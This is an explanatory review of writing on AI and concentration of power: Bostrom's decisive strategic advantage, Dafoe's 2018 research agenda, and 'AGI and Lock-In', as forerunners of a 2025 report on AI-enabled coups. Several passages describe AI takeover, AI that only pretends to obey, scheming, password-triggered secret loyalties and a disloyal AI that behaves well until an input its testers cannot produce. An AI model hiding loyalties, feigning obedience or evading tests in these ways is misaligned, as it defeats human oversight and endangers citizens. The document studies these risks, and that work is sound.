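# Writing on AI and the concentration of power before the 2025 report on AI-enabled coups

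## The 2025 coups report and Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" (2014)

In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to seize control of a state illegitimately. The fullest account of the danger is *AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published through the research group Forethought in April 2025. Coup plotters have always needed other people, especially soldiers, who can refuse to help. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons design, hacking and planning would let a leader seize power without these people. They think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the biggest AI projects, and that established democracies are also at risk.

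The argument rests on three risk factors. *Singular loyalty* means that AI systems openly obey one leader, replacing staff who might refuse. For instance, robot soldiers could follow the president's orders even when the orders are illegal. *Secret loyalty* means that AI systems serve one person or group while seeming to serve others. A chief executive might have a company's AI systems pass a hidden loyalty on to each new generation until an army buys a system that has it. *Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most powerful AI.

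In an AI takeover, by contrast, AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals, and no human ends up in charge. Alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals it is meant to pursue, would prevent a takeover but would not by itself prevent a coup, since a plotter wants obedient AI. Forethought allows that someone might stage a coup with AI that only pretends to obey, then rule until the AI systems seize power themselves.

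By 2025, people had been writing about AI and extreme concentrations of power for over a decade, often with quite different dangers in mind. Four questions help to tell these dangers apart: who gains power, over whom, by what means, and what keeps them there. In the coups report, a small group uses AI systems to gain power over a state, and perhaps later over the rest of the world. These systems replace or overpower the people whose cooperation the group would otherwise need, and then keep the group in office.

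### What the coups report cites

In its opening pages, Forethought's 2025 report cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the risks of advanced AI to a wide readership. The citation concerns the danger that misaligned AI might seize power, rather than the report's main subject, people using AI to seize power. The report also cites a later Bostrom paper, *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, twice, once on catastrophic risks from misuse and loss of control and once on the safety benefits of centralizing AI development.

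The closest documented link is to "AGI and Lock-In", by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which Forethought cites for the claim that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely. Finnveden also co-wrote the 2025 report.

The 2025 report also draws on more specialised work. It cites Davidson's earlier work on takeoff speeds and Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) for the idea that AI progress might suddenly accelerate. Secret loyalty is closely related to "scheming", where an AI system hides unintended goals that arose in training, but with a secret loyalty someone has built in the deception deliberately. The notes cite Joe Carlsmith and Evan Hubinger on scheming. The report cites the political scientist Milan Svolik for the claim that even dictators depend on others, although Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda had already raised the prospect of dictators who no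 longer need soldiers' consent.

Neither Dafoe nor Holden Karnofsky appears in the reference list. The acknowledgements include thanks to Karnofsky, Shulman and Daniel Kokotajlo for comments. This suggests that they engaged with the report before publication, but it is rather weak evidence that any particular idea came from them.

### How large a lead is large enough

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether one of several projects racing to build machine intelligence far beyond the human level could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He calls such a lead a *decisive strategic advantage*, or superiority in technology and other means sufficient for complete world domination. The EA Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from every present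 and future attack.

Whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage depends first on the speed of the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts hours, days or weeks, and slow if it lasts years or decades. He compares those durations with the time gaps between rivals in six twentieth-century technology races.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
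|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

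(The 36 months for the fusion bomb run to 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew most of its power from fusion. The 1953 test was a lesser device.)

These gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. In a fast takeoff, the leader would almost certainly finish before the runner-up had begun. In a slow one, several projects would go through the transition at the same time, and at medium speed either outcome is possible. The sample is small, however, with only six races between the same two superpowers, and all six needed heavy hardware. Bostrom concedes that large software projects might be a better comparison and that their lags are hard to measure.

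However, projects that go through the transition at the same time may still finish at different times. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with one project six months ahead of the next. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the *crossover*, the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone outside it does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. It gets there three months before the follower reaches the crossover.

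The preceding chapter has a small mathematical model that explains why growth might bend upwards like this. A system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose that outsiders supply a constant effort c and that the difficulty falls as 1/I. Then:

dI/dt = cI

This is ordinary exponential growth, and Bostrom sets c so that capability doubles every 18 months. At the crossover the system's own effort, I, has come to equal c, and from then on both count:

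dI/dt = (c + I)I

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months capability has grown a thousandfold. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, it has grown slightly less than fourfold since its own crossover by the time the leader has grown a thousandfold, even though neither project has done anything cleverer than the other. Bostrom offers the equations only as an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that improvement keeps getting easier.

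Followers can also copy a leader, which normally limits its lead. One reason Bostrom gives for thinking that copying might fail here is that an AI system could keep secrets better than a human organisation. Human organisations leak because their members have interests of their own. An AI system would have "perfectly loyal parts", with no disgruntled employees for a competitor to poach or bribe, so it could pursue secret plans for longer. This is close to the 2025 report's idea of singular loyalty, except that the parts are loyal to the AI system rather than to a human leader.

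The chapter leaves open which humans might be in control. A lone hacker might make the final breakthrough, or governments might nationalise any project that looked close. Bostrom separates the people who build a system from the people who decide what it is for. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but they answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. He doesn't ask what happens if somebody in the middle of that chain stops answering to the people above, which is the central question of the coups report.

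### From advantage to singleton

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The term does not specify who that agency is, and Bostrom's earlier paper *What is a Singleton?* lists a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine as possible examples.

To judge whether the leader would take that step, Bostrom looks to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons and it may have been able to dominate every other country. It could have built up its arsenal, then threatened or bombed the industry of any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both advocated threatening or carrying out a first strike. The United States instead tried the Baruch plan of 1946, under which it would have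 given up its monopoly to an international agency, and the great powers would have had no veto on nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the Soviet Union's rivals would easily outvote it, and he rejected the plan.

Bostrom attributes the restraint largely to the moral, economic, political and human toll of conquering the world by nuclear war, which would have been almost unthinkable even with a monopoly. It's also doubtful that the advantage was decisive. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, a commenter called Lumifer objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a huge part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities might have led it to invade the rest of Europe. Grace argued, more usefully for this report, that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the bomb,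 a small group inside the project would have found it hard to do so.

Bostrom thinks an AI would have fewer reasons than people do to hold back from using a decisive strategic advantage. People mostly value additional resources less as they acquire more. Hardly anyone would stake everything they own on a coin toss to double it, and a state won't risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of a tenfold expansion, but an AI's goals might make such gambles attractive. People also follow moral rules and social roles, or settle for good enough. They know that revolutions often disappoint revolutionaries, while a superintelligence might predict the outcome with more confidence. A large enough lead would also let anyone, including human rulers, take control with less harm. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anyone.

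The remaining restraint is conspirators' fear of one another, and this is the closest the chapter comes to describing a coup among insiders. In its example, a hundred people are in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could take it and exclude the other forty, but then thirty-five of the sixty could exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could exclude the last fifteen. Any of the hundred might be excluded later, so each has a reason to defend the existing rules and not start, whereas an AI that is a single unified agent does not face this risk.

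Bostrom uses the example to show that AI differs from human conspiracies. He doesn't consider a human conspirator who has AI, against whom the safeguard looks much weaker. Forethought describes a coup leader who starts with some human supporters and then replaces them all, including the closest allies, with loyal AI systems. That leader has the unity that Bostrom attributed only to the AI. The other ninety-nine probably have even more reason to be afraid than before, so they might refuse to begin, but their refusal no longer matters once AI systems have replaced them.

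So in chapter 5, a project, or the AI it has built, prevails over all the other projects and states on Earth. It does so through a technological lead, and its dominance lasts because no rival remains. A reader would learn little from the chapter about how a president might get rid of a legislature.

### The case that nobody gets far ahead

The best-known objection to this picture is that AI progress will be gradual and widely shared. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made part of this argument in the 2014 reading group. He agreed that a very fast change in capability could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. A team with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times as productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at ten thousand times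 it would have a modest fraction of world output. He also thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to plunder everyone else.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's forecast that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. Kokotajlo still put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

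His argument starts from the claim that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. An example would be the Germany of 1939 facing the world of 1910. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But at ten to a hundred times the pace, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years, and leads of that size are fairly common in technology.

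Kokotajlo argues that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without out-inventing the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes or hoards them, and everyone can use what is published. A leader that hoards has its own secrets as well as the public discoveries, which is more than any single rival has, and the gap widens with time. Leaks and spies would narrow it, but he doubts that espionage would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

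The argument is clever, though some of the numbers are generous. In his closing scenario the leader is six months ahead, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress. At ten to a hundred times the pace, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it exceeds 30 years only if progress is at least sixty times as fast. His larger figures are right only if the world has sped up further by then. Funding is also a problem, because a project that sells nothing depends on its backers. In an economy growing that quickly, the backers of a secretive project would soon be poor compared with the owners of firms that sell their inventions and reinvest the proceeds. A government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy, which makes the scenario more plausible for a state than for a company.

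Kokotajlo was concerned about an unaligned AI inside the leading project. Like Bostrom, he was not worried about human usurpers. He said he didn't expect a human group to take over the world, and he thought that people who had aligned their AI might well decline to use the advantage.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang raised a newer objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), arguing that a state which sought sole dominance through AI would provoke sabotage from its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks on its AI projects to physical strikes on data centres. They compared this standoff to nuclear deterrence. Bostrom had partly anticipated the idea in 2014, when he wrote that a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it could not acquire. The deterrent only works if rivals notice the bid in time, which is doubtful if the decisive period lasts weeks. Because it operates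 between states, it also offers little to citizens whose own head of state is the plotter, unless the sabotage happens to hit the systems the plotter is relying on.

The coups report gives some evidence of how large the leads were in spring 2025. By April, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the leaderboard for GPQA Diamond, a difficult science benchmark. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind had ever led on two mathematics benchmarks, but Forethought adds that many other organisations were close behind. On that measure, nobody had anything like a decisive strategic advantage, and Christiano's picture of several projects bunched closely together looked right.

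But a leaderboard can miss unreleased models, which developers already use internally for months before the public gets them. Forethought warns that such delays could come to mean a very large gap, and gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company had demonstrated in December 2024 but still not released the following April. How much a few months matter depends on the pace of AI progress. The report gives Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would yield three years' worth of progress at recent rates, about the distance between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The table also shows four-month gaps for satellites and intercontinental missiles. A close race in April 2025 is therefore fairly good evidence about the race at that time, but it may not show how close the race will be later.

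It is even weaker evidence about coups, because a coup doesn't require a lead over every rival. Forethought considers the danger serious even if several companies are equally capable, since a chief executive or a president needs only to overpower or paralyse the people who might resist at home. A small force can be enough to do this. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana.

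## Dafoe's 2018 research agenda: dictators who no longer need soldiers' consent

Forces as small as those in Dahomey and Ghana succeed only if the rest of the army stands aside, and a ruler may need thousands of soldiers to put down a revolt. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018) raised the possibility that AI could end rulers' and coup plotters' dependence on soldiers' consent.

Dafoe ran the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His paper, dated 27 August 2018, is a research agenda for a field that GovAI described that year as "in its infancy". Most of the paper's 53 pages consist of questions and reading suggestions for researchers, and Dafoe often gives one sentence to the kind of argument that Bostrom develops over a chapter. He warns that some of the topics lie outside his expertise, and says he doesn't mean to imply that the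 extreme risks he concentrates on are likely.

### Robust totalitarianism

Dafoe's introduction lists four sources of catastrophic risk. The first is *robust totalitarianism*, a total dictatorship that AI makes hard to resist or remove. The others are war between great powers, superhuman AI that isn't fully aligned with human values, and competition so harsh that everyone has to sacrifice what they value to keep up. The order probably isn't a ranking, since he later suggests international security may be the most important political topic.

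He thinks power could shift from the public towards elites, and "especially leaders", because of advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons, and the sensors and digital records that would let a government follow everyone. Democracies could then backslide, or someone could capture them, and the new regime could use the same technologies to consolidate its rule. "Capture" is the closest he comes to discussing a coup, and he doesn't describe how one would happen.

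Dafoe also does not say why leaders should gain more than other elites. A likely reason is that generals, police chiefs and party officials have influence because a leader needs their help. If machines could do their work, these elites would lose that influence along with everyone else.

In the abstract of his January 2018 talk at Stanford, *Governing the AI Revolution*, Dafoe had used a milder phrase, "reinforced authoritarianism". By the abstract of the August agenda, this had become "reinforced totalitarianism". Authoritarian rulers mainly want obedience, but totalitarian rulers also try to control private life and thought, which would make lie detectors much more useful to them.

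Bostrom was writing about AI far beyond the human level, but Dafoe thought that AI could bring about a catastrophic form of totalitarianism before it reached that level. He described his questions about domestic politics as generally less relevant if the next ten years brought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. He seems to have pictured a gradual change in how countries are governed. The coups report focuses more on what a small group could do during a burst of very fast AI progress.

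### What shapes a government

Section 4.1 of the agenda lists six factors that help determine whether a government is liberal and democratic: the distribution of wealth, and the technologies available for surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advice and collective action. Dafoe expects AI to increase inequality and thinks better surveillance, repression and persuasion could strengthen governments against their citizens. Better tools for advice and collective action could help the citizens.

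Dafoe argues that AI will make wealth more unequal by shrinking the share of income that goes to workers, since capital is spread much more unequally than the ability to work. Digital products also cost almost nothing to copy, so the best firm can take most of a market. He relies on existing research on inequality for the next step, that unequal wealth makes government less democratic.

Dafoe discusses surveillance in more detail. Search queries, emails, phone locations and face recognition might soon reveal what people do, what they intend and whom they know, without anyone questioning them. He thinks this would first strengthen whoever can use the information, plausibly authoritarian governments in particular. A state could then use profiles of individuals and maps of their social networks to find and disrupt groups working against it. Dafoe includes "scalable and effective persuasion"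 in the same list of tools but doesn't explain how it would work.

### The soldiers who refuse

In section 4.1.3, Dafoe writes that autonomous weapons could let a dictator repress people "without requiring the consent of military officers or personnel", whose consent has historically been one check on leaders. This is the agenda's most important sentence for the later literature on coups.

Dafoe doesn't spell out the mechanism, but it is fairly simple. Suppose a ruler wants to clear a square full of protesters. The order goes to officers, who pass it on to soldiers, and any of them can refuse, stall or change sides. If enough of them do, the order fails and the ruler may lose power. Rulers know this, so they hold back some orders. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a human decision, so the ruler could send the order straight to the machines. No officer or soldier could then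 refuse it, and the ruler would have less reason to hold back.

The failed Soviet coup of August 1991 is an example of this check. Hardline officials detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, where crowds gathered around the Russian parliament building. The troops never stormed it, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters were also hesitant and badly organised, so the soldiers' reluctance was probably not the only reason it failed.

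Tom Malinowski, then the Washington director of Human Rights Watch (2012), used this case to make the same point six years before Dafoe. He listed it with the falls of Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia as cases where troops would not fire on their own people. He wrote that a dictator with autonomous drones would have "an army that will never refuse an order, no matter how immoral". Three days earlier, Human Rights Watch (2012) and a Harvard Law School clinic had published *Losing Humanity*, a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Most of it concerns civilians in wartime, but one paragraph makes the same argument, describing the weapons as ideal tools for autocrats, who would no longer have to fear a rebellion by their own forces.

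The argument was already public in 2012. Dafoe cites nobody for his sentence, and the similarity may be a coincidence. His contribution was to include the point in a research agenda about advanced AI, alongside surveillance and persuasion. In the coups report, the point becomes part of the concept of singular loyalty. Three of Malinowski's four cases, like Dafoe's sentence, concern rulers already in power, while the Soviet case concerns an attempt to seize it.

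It is unclear how much a dictator would gain from replacing human soldiers, who are already an unreliable check. Many armies have fired on crowds. Malinowski thought that even Bashar al-Assad had to consider that Syria's troops had a breaking point. Assad stayed in power with human soldiers for another twelve years, until much of the army stopped fighting in December 2024.

Autonomous weapons would still need people to fuel, arm, repair and launch them, and those people could refuse. A ruler might threaten them with drones from another base, but that comes close to starting a civil war inside the army. The military's power to refuse would weaken before it disappeared, because a ruler needs fewer mechanics than riflemen, and a mechanic in a hangar never has to look at the protesters. To do without consent altogether, a ruler would have to automate the support work too, which is a much bigger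 job than building a weapon that picks its own targets.

Another reply is that engineers could program the weapons to refuse unlawful orders. Malinowski considered robots that apply the Geneva Conventions, and answered that an unscrupulous government could simply switch the ethics off. His answer is strong for a dictator who already controls the programmers, but weaker for a president still planning a coup, because a legislature or a rival ministry might control the settings until the coup succeeds.

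Human Rights Watch wanted a treaty, but none exists yet. UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). About 100 countries had backed binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The talks were held under a convention on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. The convention covers armed conflict but not riots and other internal disturbances. Rules on how armies use these weapons in war might therefore do little for protesters, although a ban on building the weapons would help them.

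### What citizens might gain

Dafoe also considers ways that AI could help citizens rather than dictators. Personal AI advisers could help people follow politics and act on their interests with little effort. AI translation could let people organise across languages, and filters could steer them away from unreliable news or help them find counter-arguments. If lie detection worked and people trusted it, politicians might have to become more sincere or better at deceiving themselves.

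AI could also make it easier for people to act together. Software could search social media for scattered supporters of a neglected position and organize them into a coalition. Dafoe gives the example of American voters who like a third-party candidate but don't want to waste their votes. They could each promise to vote for the candidate if 40% of the rest of the electorate agreed to do the same.

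In Dafoe's account, surveillance could also make officials more accountable, or let countries check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI. Some cryptographic methods allow a computer to analyse data that stays encrypted, so the police could look for evidence of a crime without being able to read everyone's messages.

These benefits are possible, but they may come too late. Dafoe thinks that good personal advisers might require something close to AGI, whereas face recognition already worked in 2018. A search tool that helps an organiser find supporters of a neglected cause can also help the secret police find them. Privacy-protecting surveillance works only if the government chooses it, and a would-be dictator has no reason to. Most of these ideas help people to vote, argue and organise, which protects them only while the government still has to care about votes and protests.

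### Companies, states and closed research

In the pages on the world economy, Dafoe describes a cycle in which a company with better AI attracts more customers, collects more data from them and uses the data to improve its AI. Since AI services are expensive to develop and cheap to supply, a few firms might capture most of the value worldwide. Countries without such firms could fall behind, and governments might support national champions in response. Companies and their home countries would gain wealth at the expense of other countries, but Dafoe doesn't ask whether a company could use that wealth to take control of its own government.

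Dafoe is more interested in governments taking control of companies. In 2018 researchers still published most basic AI research openly, and he thought this could change if states came to see AI as a military asset or a catastrophic danger. He asks which legal tools a state could use to close research and control AI companies, and how the companies might respond. Closing research may be safer if a close race makes developers careless, because the leader could keep a large lead by stopping its discoveries from spreading.

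That remedy could make the other danger worse, because a government that closes research to keep its lead could end up with the exclusive access that the coups report warns about. Dafoe sees part of this problem. He writes that preventing disasters from unsafe AI may require "concentration of power and authority", and that any institution with such power must be able to resist hijacking. For protection he lists elections, independent courts, constitutional rights, divided powers and federalism, which countries already use. All of these need someone to enforce them, and he doesn't say who would enforce a court's ruling against a president whose soldiers are machines.

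The agenda doesn't cover secret loyalties or company leaders who plot to take over a state. This is a little surprising, because the introduction describes a leading AI lab that expects to develop superhuman abilities in areas such as persuasion, hacking and strategy within 6 to 24 months. Dafoe asks how the lab could develop these abilities safely and for everyone's benefit, but not what would happen if its chief executive wanted to take power. He mentions whistleblower protection and technical checks on AI systems, both of which might expose a plot, but only as ways to help build safe AI.

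The acknowledgements are better evidence of a connection to the coups report than any passage in the text. Dafoe thanks Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote that report seven years later, as well as Karnofsky and Shulman, for comments, conversations and related work. He also thanks several dozen other people, so this shows contact but not much more. The one passage he credits to Shulman, who later proposed safeguards for automated armies, is in the part on AI advisers and collective action.

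### Two related texts from 2018

Dafoe developed the argument further in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), written with Bostrom and Carrick Flynn. They also thank Hadshar and Shulman. The paper considers how superintelligence might concentrate wealth and influence, in the extreme case until one country, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. They think this is more likely than in ordinary times, but don't claim that it is likely. One route is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Another is automated security and surveillance, which could let a regime survive without support from the public or wider elites, so its members could keep more of the country's output for themselves. The paper cites earlier work by political scientists for this motive, which the agenda covers in less detail.

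Bostrom and colleagues argue that most people would rather be sure of having power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives, although the expected amount of power is the same. This is a reason to keep power widely spread. But they also want some actor to have the option of forming a singleton if nothing else could prevent a global catastrophe. They don't explain how to deny that option to someone who wants it for other reasons.

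OpenAI's Charter, also published in 2018, commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but does not specify how much concentration is undue or who decides. It also commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. That might make a race less dangerous, but it would leave fewer projects with AGI.

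The company's newer document, *Our principles* (2026), is more direct about who might end up with the power. In it, chief executive Sam Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and promises to resist it. He also says that AI labs should not make the key decisions about AI on their own, but doesn't say what would stop a lab from doing so.

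## AGI and Lock-In (2022): whether a regime served by AI could last indefinitely

A lab or a government that used AI to take power would still have to keep it. Dictators die, allies desert them and neighbours invade, and no totalitarian regime has yet lasted a century. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether AGI could remove these limits, and they think it probably could. They write little about who would gain power or how, and focus almost entirely on what could keep an institution in place afterwards.

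Finnveden, who later co-wrote the coups report, was the lead author. Parts of the text began as an unfinished report that Riedel, a physicist, prepared at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Shulman contributed many of the ideas. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), Riedel had already considered whether an AGI could fix its goals permanently. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, relied on those notes in *Weak point in "most important century"* (November 2021), where he called his own earlier discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 paper supplies much of the detail missing from that discussion.

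### Three claims and a definition

*AGI and Lock-In* makes three claims about a world with AGI. People could preserve very detailed descriptions of values far into the future without losing any detail. With enough investment, they could build AGI-run institutions that competently pursue those values until something outside stops them. If most of the strongest countries jointly founded such an institution and armed it against outside threats, it could last for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

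All three claims are about what is feasible, and "AGI and Lock-In" states that they are not forecasts. Perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never revise.

*AGI and Lock-In* defines *lock-in* in terms of predictability. Before a lock-in event, some important feature of the long-term future is quite uncertain, and afterwards far fewer outcomes have a serious chance. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord had instead described lock-in as the point when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

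The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a dictator leaves the state to AI guardians built to uphold a particular religion. The guardians could abolish the religion tomorrow, but their goals mean they never will. It is unclear whether change is almost impossible, as Ord's definition requires, because that depends on whether the guardians count among the people who might make it. The religion is locked in under the 2022 definition, since anyone who understood the guardians could predict that it would last.

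The newer definition, as its authors admit, does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Karnofsky used the term more narrowly, to mean the same rulers or dominant ideology remaining in place indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years, which is the kind of lock-in a coup leader would want.

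### Storing values without loss

Writing already lets the dead influence the living, but only crudely. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, about a moral problem created by a new technology. With AGI, an institution could store whole minds and consult them. These might be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that had discussed a founder's wishes with the founder at great length.

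Digital storage also makes it possible to correct errors. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a piece of data, and each copy has a 1% chance of corruption, independently of the others. If it keeps three copies and trusts the majority, it goes wrong only when at least two fail:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 3 times in 10,000. With five copies, at least three have to fail, which happens about once in 100,000. Engineers have more efficient methods than plain copying, and can protect calculations as well as stored data. With this protection, a calculation of w steps takes a number of steps proportional to w log w, which is practical even when w is huge.

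These figures depend on the copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a data centre destroys every copy inside it, so the institution would also need to spread its copies around the world. Then only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

The claim that a set of values could be preserved perfectly is the strongest part of the argument in "AGI and Lock-In". But the preserved values are only a file, and something has to act on them.

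### Keeping the AI systems loyal

Today's rulers delegate to people who also want status, safety or a quiet life. Finnveden and colleagues think developers could eventually build AI systems that pursue the goal they are given much more single-mindedly than people do, test them in simulated crises, and perhaps read their internal reasoning. They acknowledge that nobody knew how to do all this in 2022.

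*AGI and Lock-In* argues, however, that lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. AI at about the human level would be enough, and an institution that had already banned rival systems could use slow and expensive methods to align it. The AI's values wouldn't have to match the founder's perfectly either, since a founder might prefer an AI that mostly agreed with them to a long line of human heirs.

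An aligned system might still drift. It has to keep learning about the world, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, new experiences could shift them. "AGI and Lock-In" suggests several checks. For a difficult decision, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and see whether they agree. It could frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. An AI engineer that had to spend a long time on a problem could work under copies of itself that had spent much less time on it and had to approve every design.

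If all this failed, the institution could stop its systems from considering the ideas that caused trouble. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change. A regime could therefore preserve even an incoherent ideology by preventing anyone from examining it closely.

"AGI and Lock-In" discusses a gap in the testing. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw an input its testers had no way to produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, and then turn against the institution. A secret loyalty could work in much the same way, triggered by a password that only the plotter knows. The paper proposes closer supervision whenever such an input appears, and better tools for reading the system's internal workings. The problem should worry dictators too, because their own engineers could have planted the password.

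### Why past regimes fell

"AGI and Lock-In" then considers a *dominant institution*, which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI systems, and tries to stay in control. The paper examines whether each of four things that have brought down governments could still threaten this institution.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious threat to a lasting regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan had almost given up guns during its isolation, and took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A world government would not face this threat, because there would be no outsiders.

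A leader's ageing and death matter because a successor may have different ideas. *AGI and Lock-In* draws on the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan pointed out that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and softened when successors such as Khrushchev and Deng were unwilling to continue to accept such suffering. These leaders could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut off contact with those countries, but it would then fall behind them. Caplan concluded that totalitarianism would be much more stable if it covered the whole world.

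Caplan also doubted that better surveillance would make such regimes last longer, because he saw secret sceptics inside the party as the real danger. He thought brain scans, genetic screening or longer lives for leaders might solve the problem. Loyal AI seems a more direct solution, because it could hold the senior posts itself and would never need a successor.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated in an analysis still unpublished in 2022 that eliminating ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's time in power. This is compatible with Caplan's view, because most dictators lose power in some other way before old age can matter, whereas Stalin and Mao had dealt with their rivals and ruled until they died. Ending ageing would therefore do little on its own, but it could matter a great deal for a ruler whom AI already protected from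 other threats.

New technology and new forms of society can also change which values succeed. Farming favoured hierarchy, for example, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. This source of change would end if people had invented every major technology. It might end much earlier if one group were so far ahead that no invention could help a weaker group catch up.

The last cause is internal rebellion. Section 3.4 covers it in only a few sentences, but they are the direct forerunner of the coups report. Some rebellions succeed because people the regime depends on, such as soldiers, either lead them or decline to stop them. If loyal AI did the work of all these people, the regime would no longer depend on anyone who could turn against it. Rebels could then win only by defeating the regime's forces, and the authors think a large enough difference in power would make that implausible.

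Dafoe had made a similar point about soldiers' consent in 2018. The 2022 paper extends it to everyone a regime needs, including administrators and the workers who produce its energy and supplies. The point then also covers the mechanics who would otherwise have to maintain a dictator's drones.

*AGI and Lock-In* presents replacing human supporters with AI as a reason a regime might never fall to a coup. The 2025 report uses the same mechanism to explain how a leader could carry one out. AI soldiers that obeyed only the president would protect the president from both a mutinous general and a court order to leave office.

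### The price of watching everyone

Strikes would no longer hurt a regime served by loyal AI, but people could still plot against the regime. Short of replacing the population, the most extreme response that "AGI and Lock-In" considers is assigning an AI watcher to every person.

*AGI and Lock-In* notes that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably had at least as much computing power as a human brain. The paper doesn't calculate a total, but at that price one AI watcher on duty all year would cost $10 × 8,760 hours, or about $88,000. One for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times what the world economy produced in 2022. If the price fell a hundredfold, the total would be about $7 trillion, or 7% of that output.

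"AGI and Lock-In" cites estimates that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. At those rates, a hundredfold fall would take between 8 and 26 years. The calculation covers only the chips and assumes that software good enough to make them competent spies already exists. There were also far too few chips in 2022, enough for a few million watchers at most. Still, cost would not be an obstacle for long in a rapidly growing economy.

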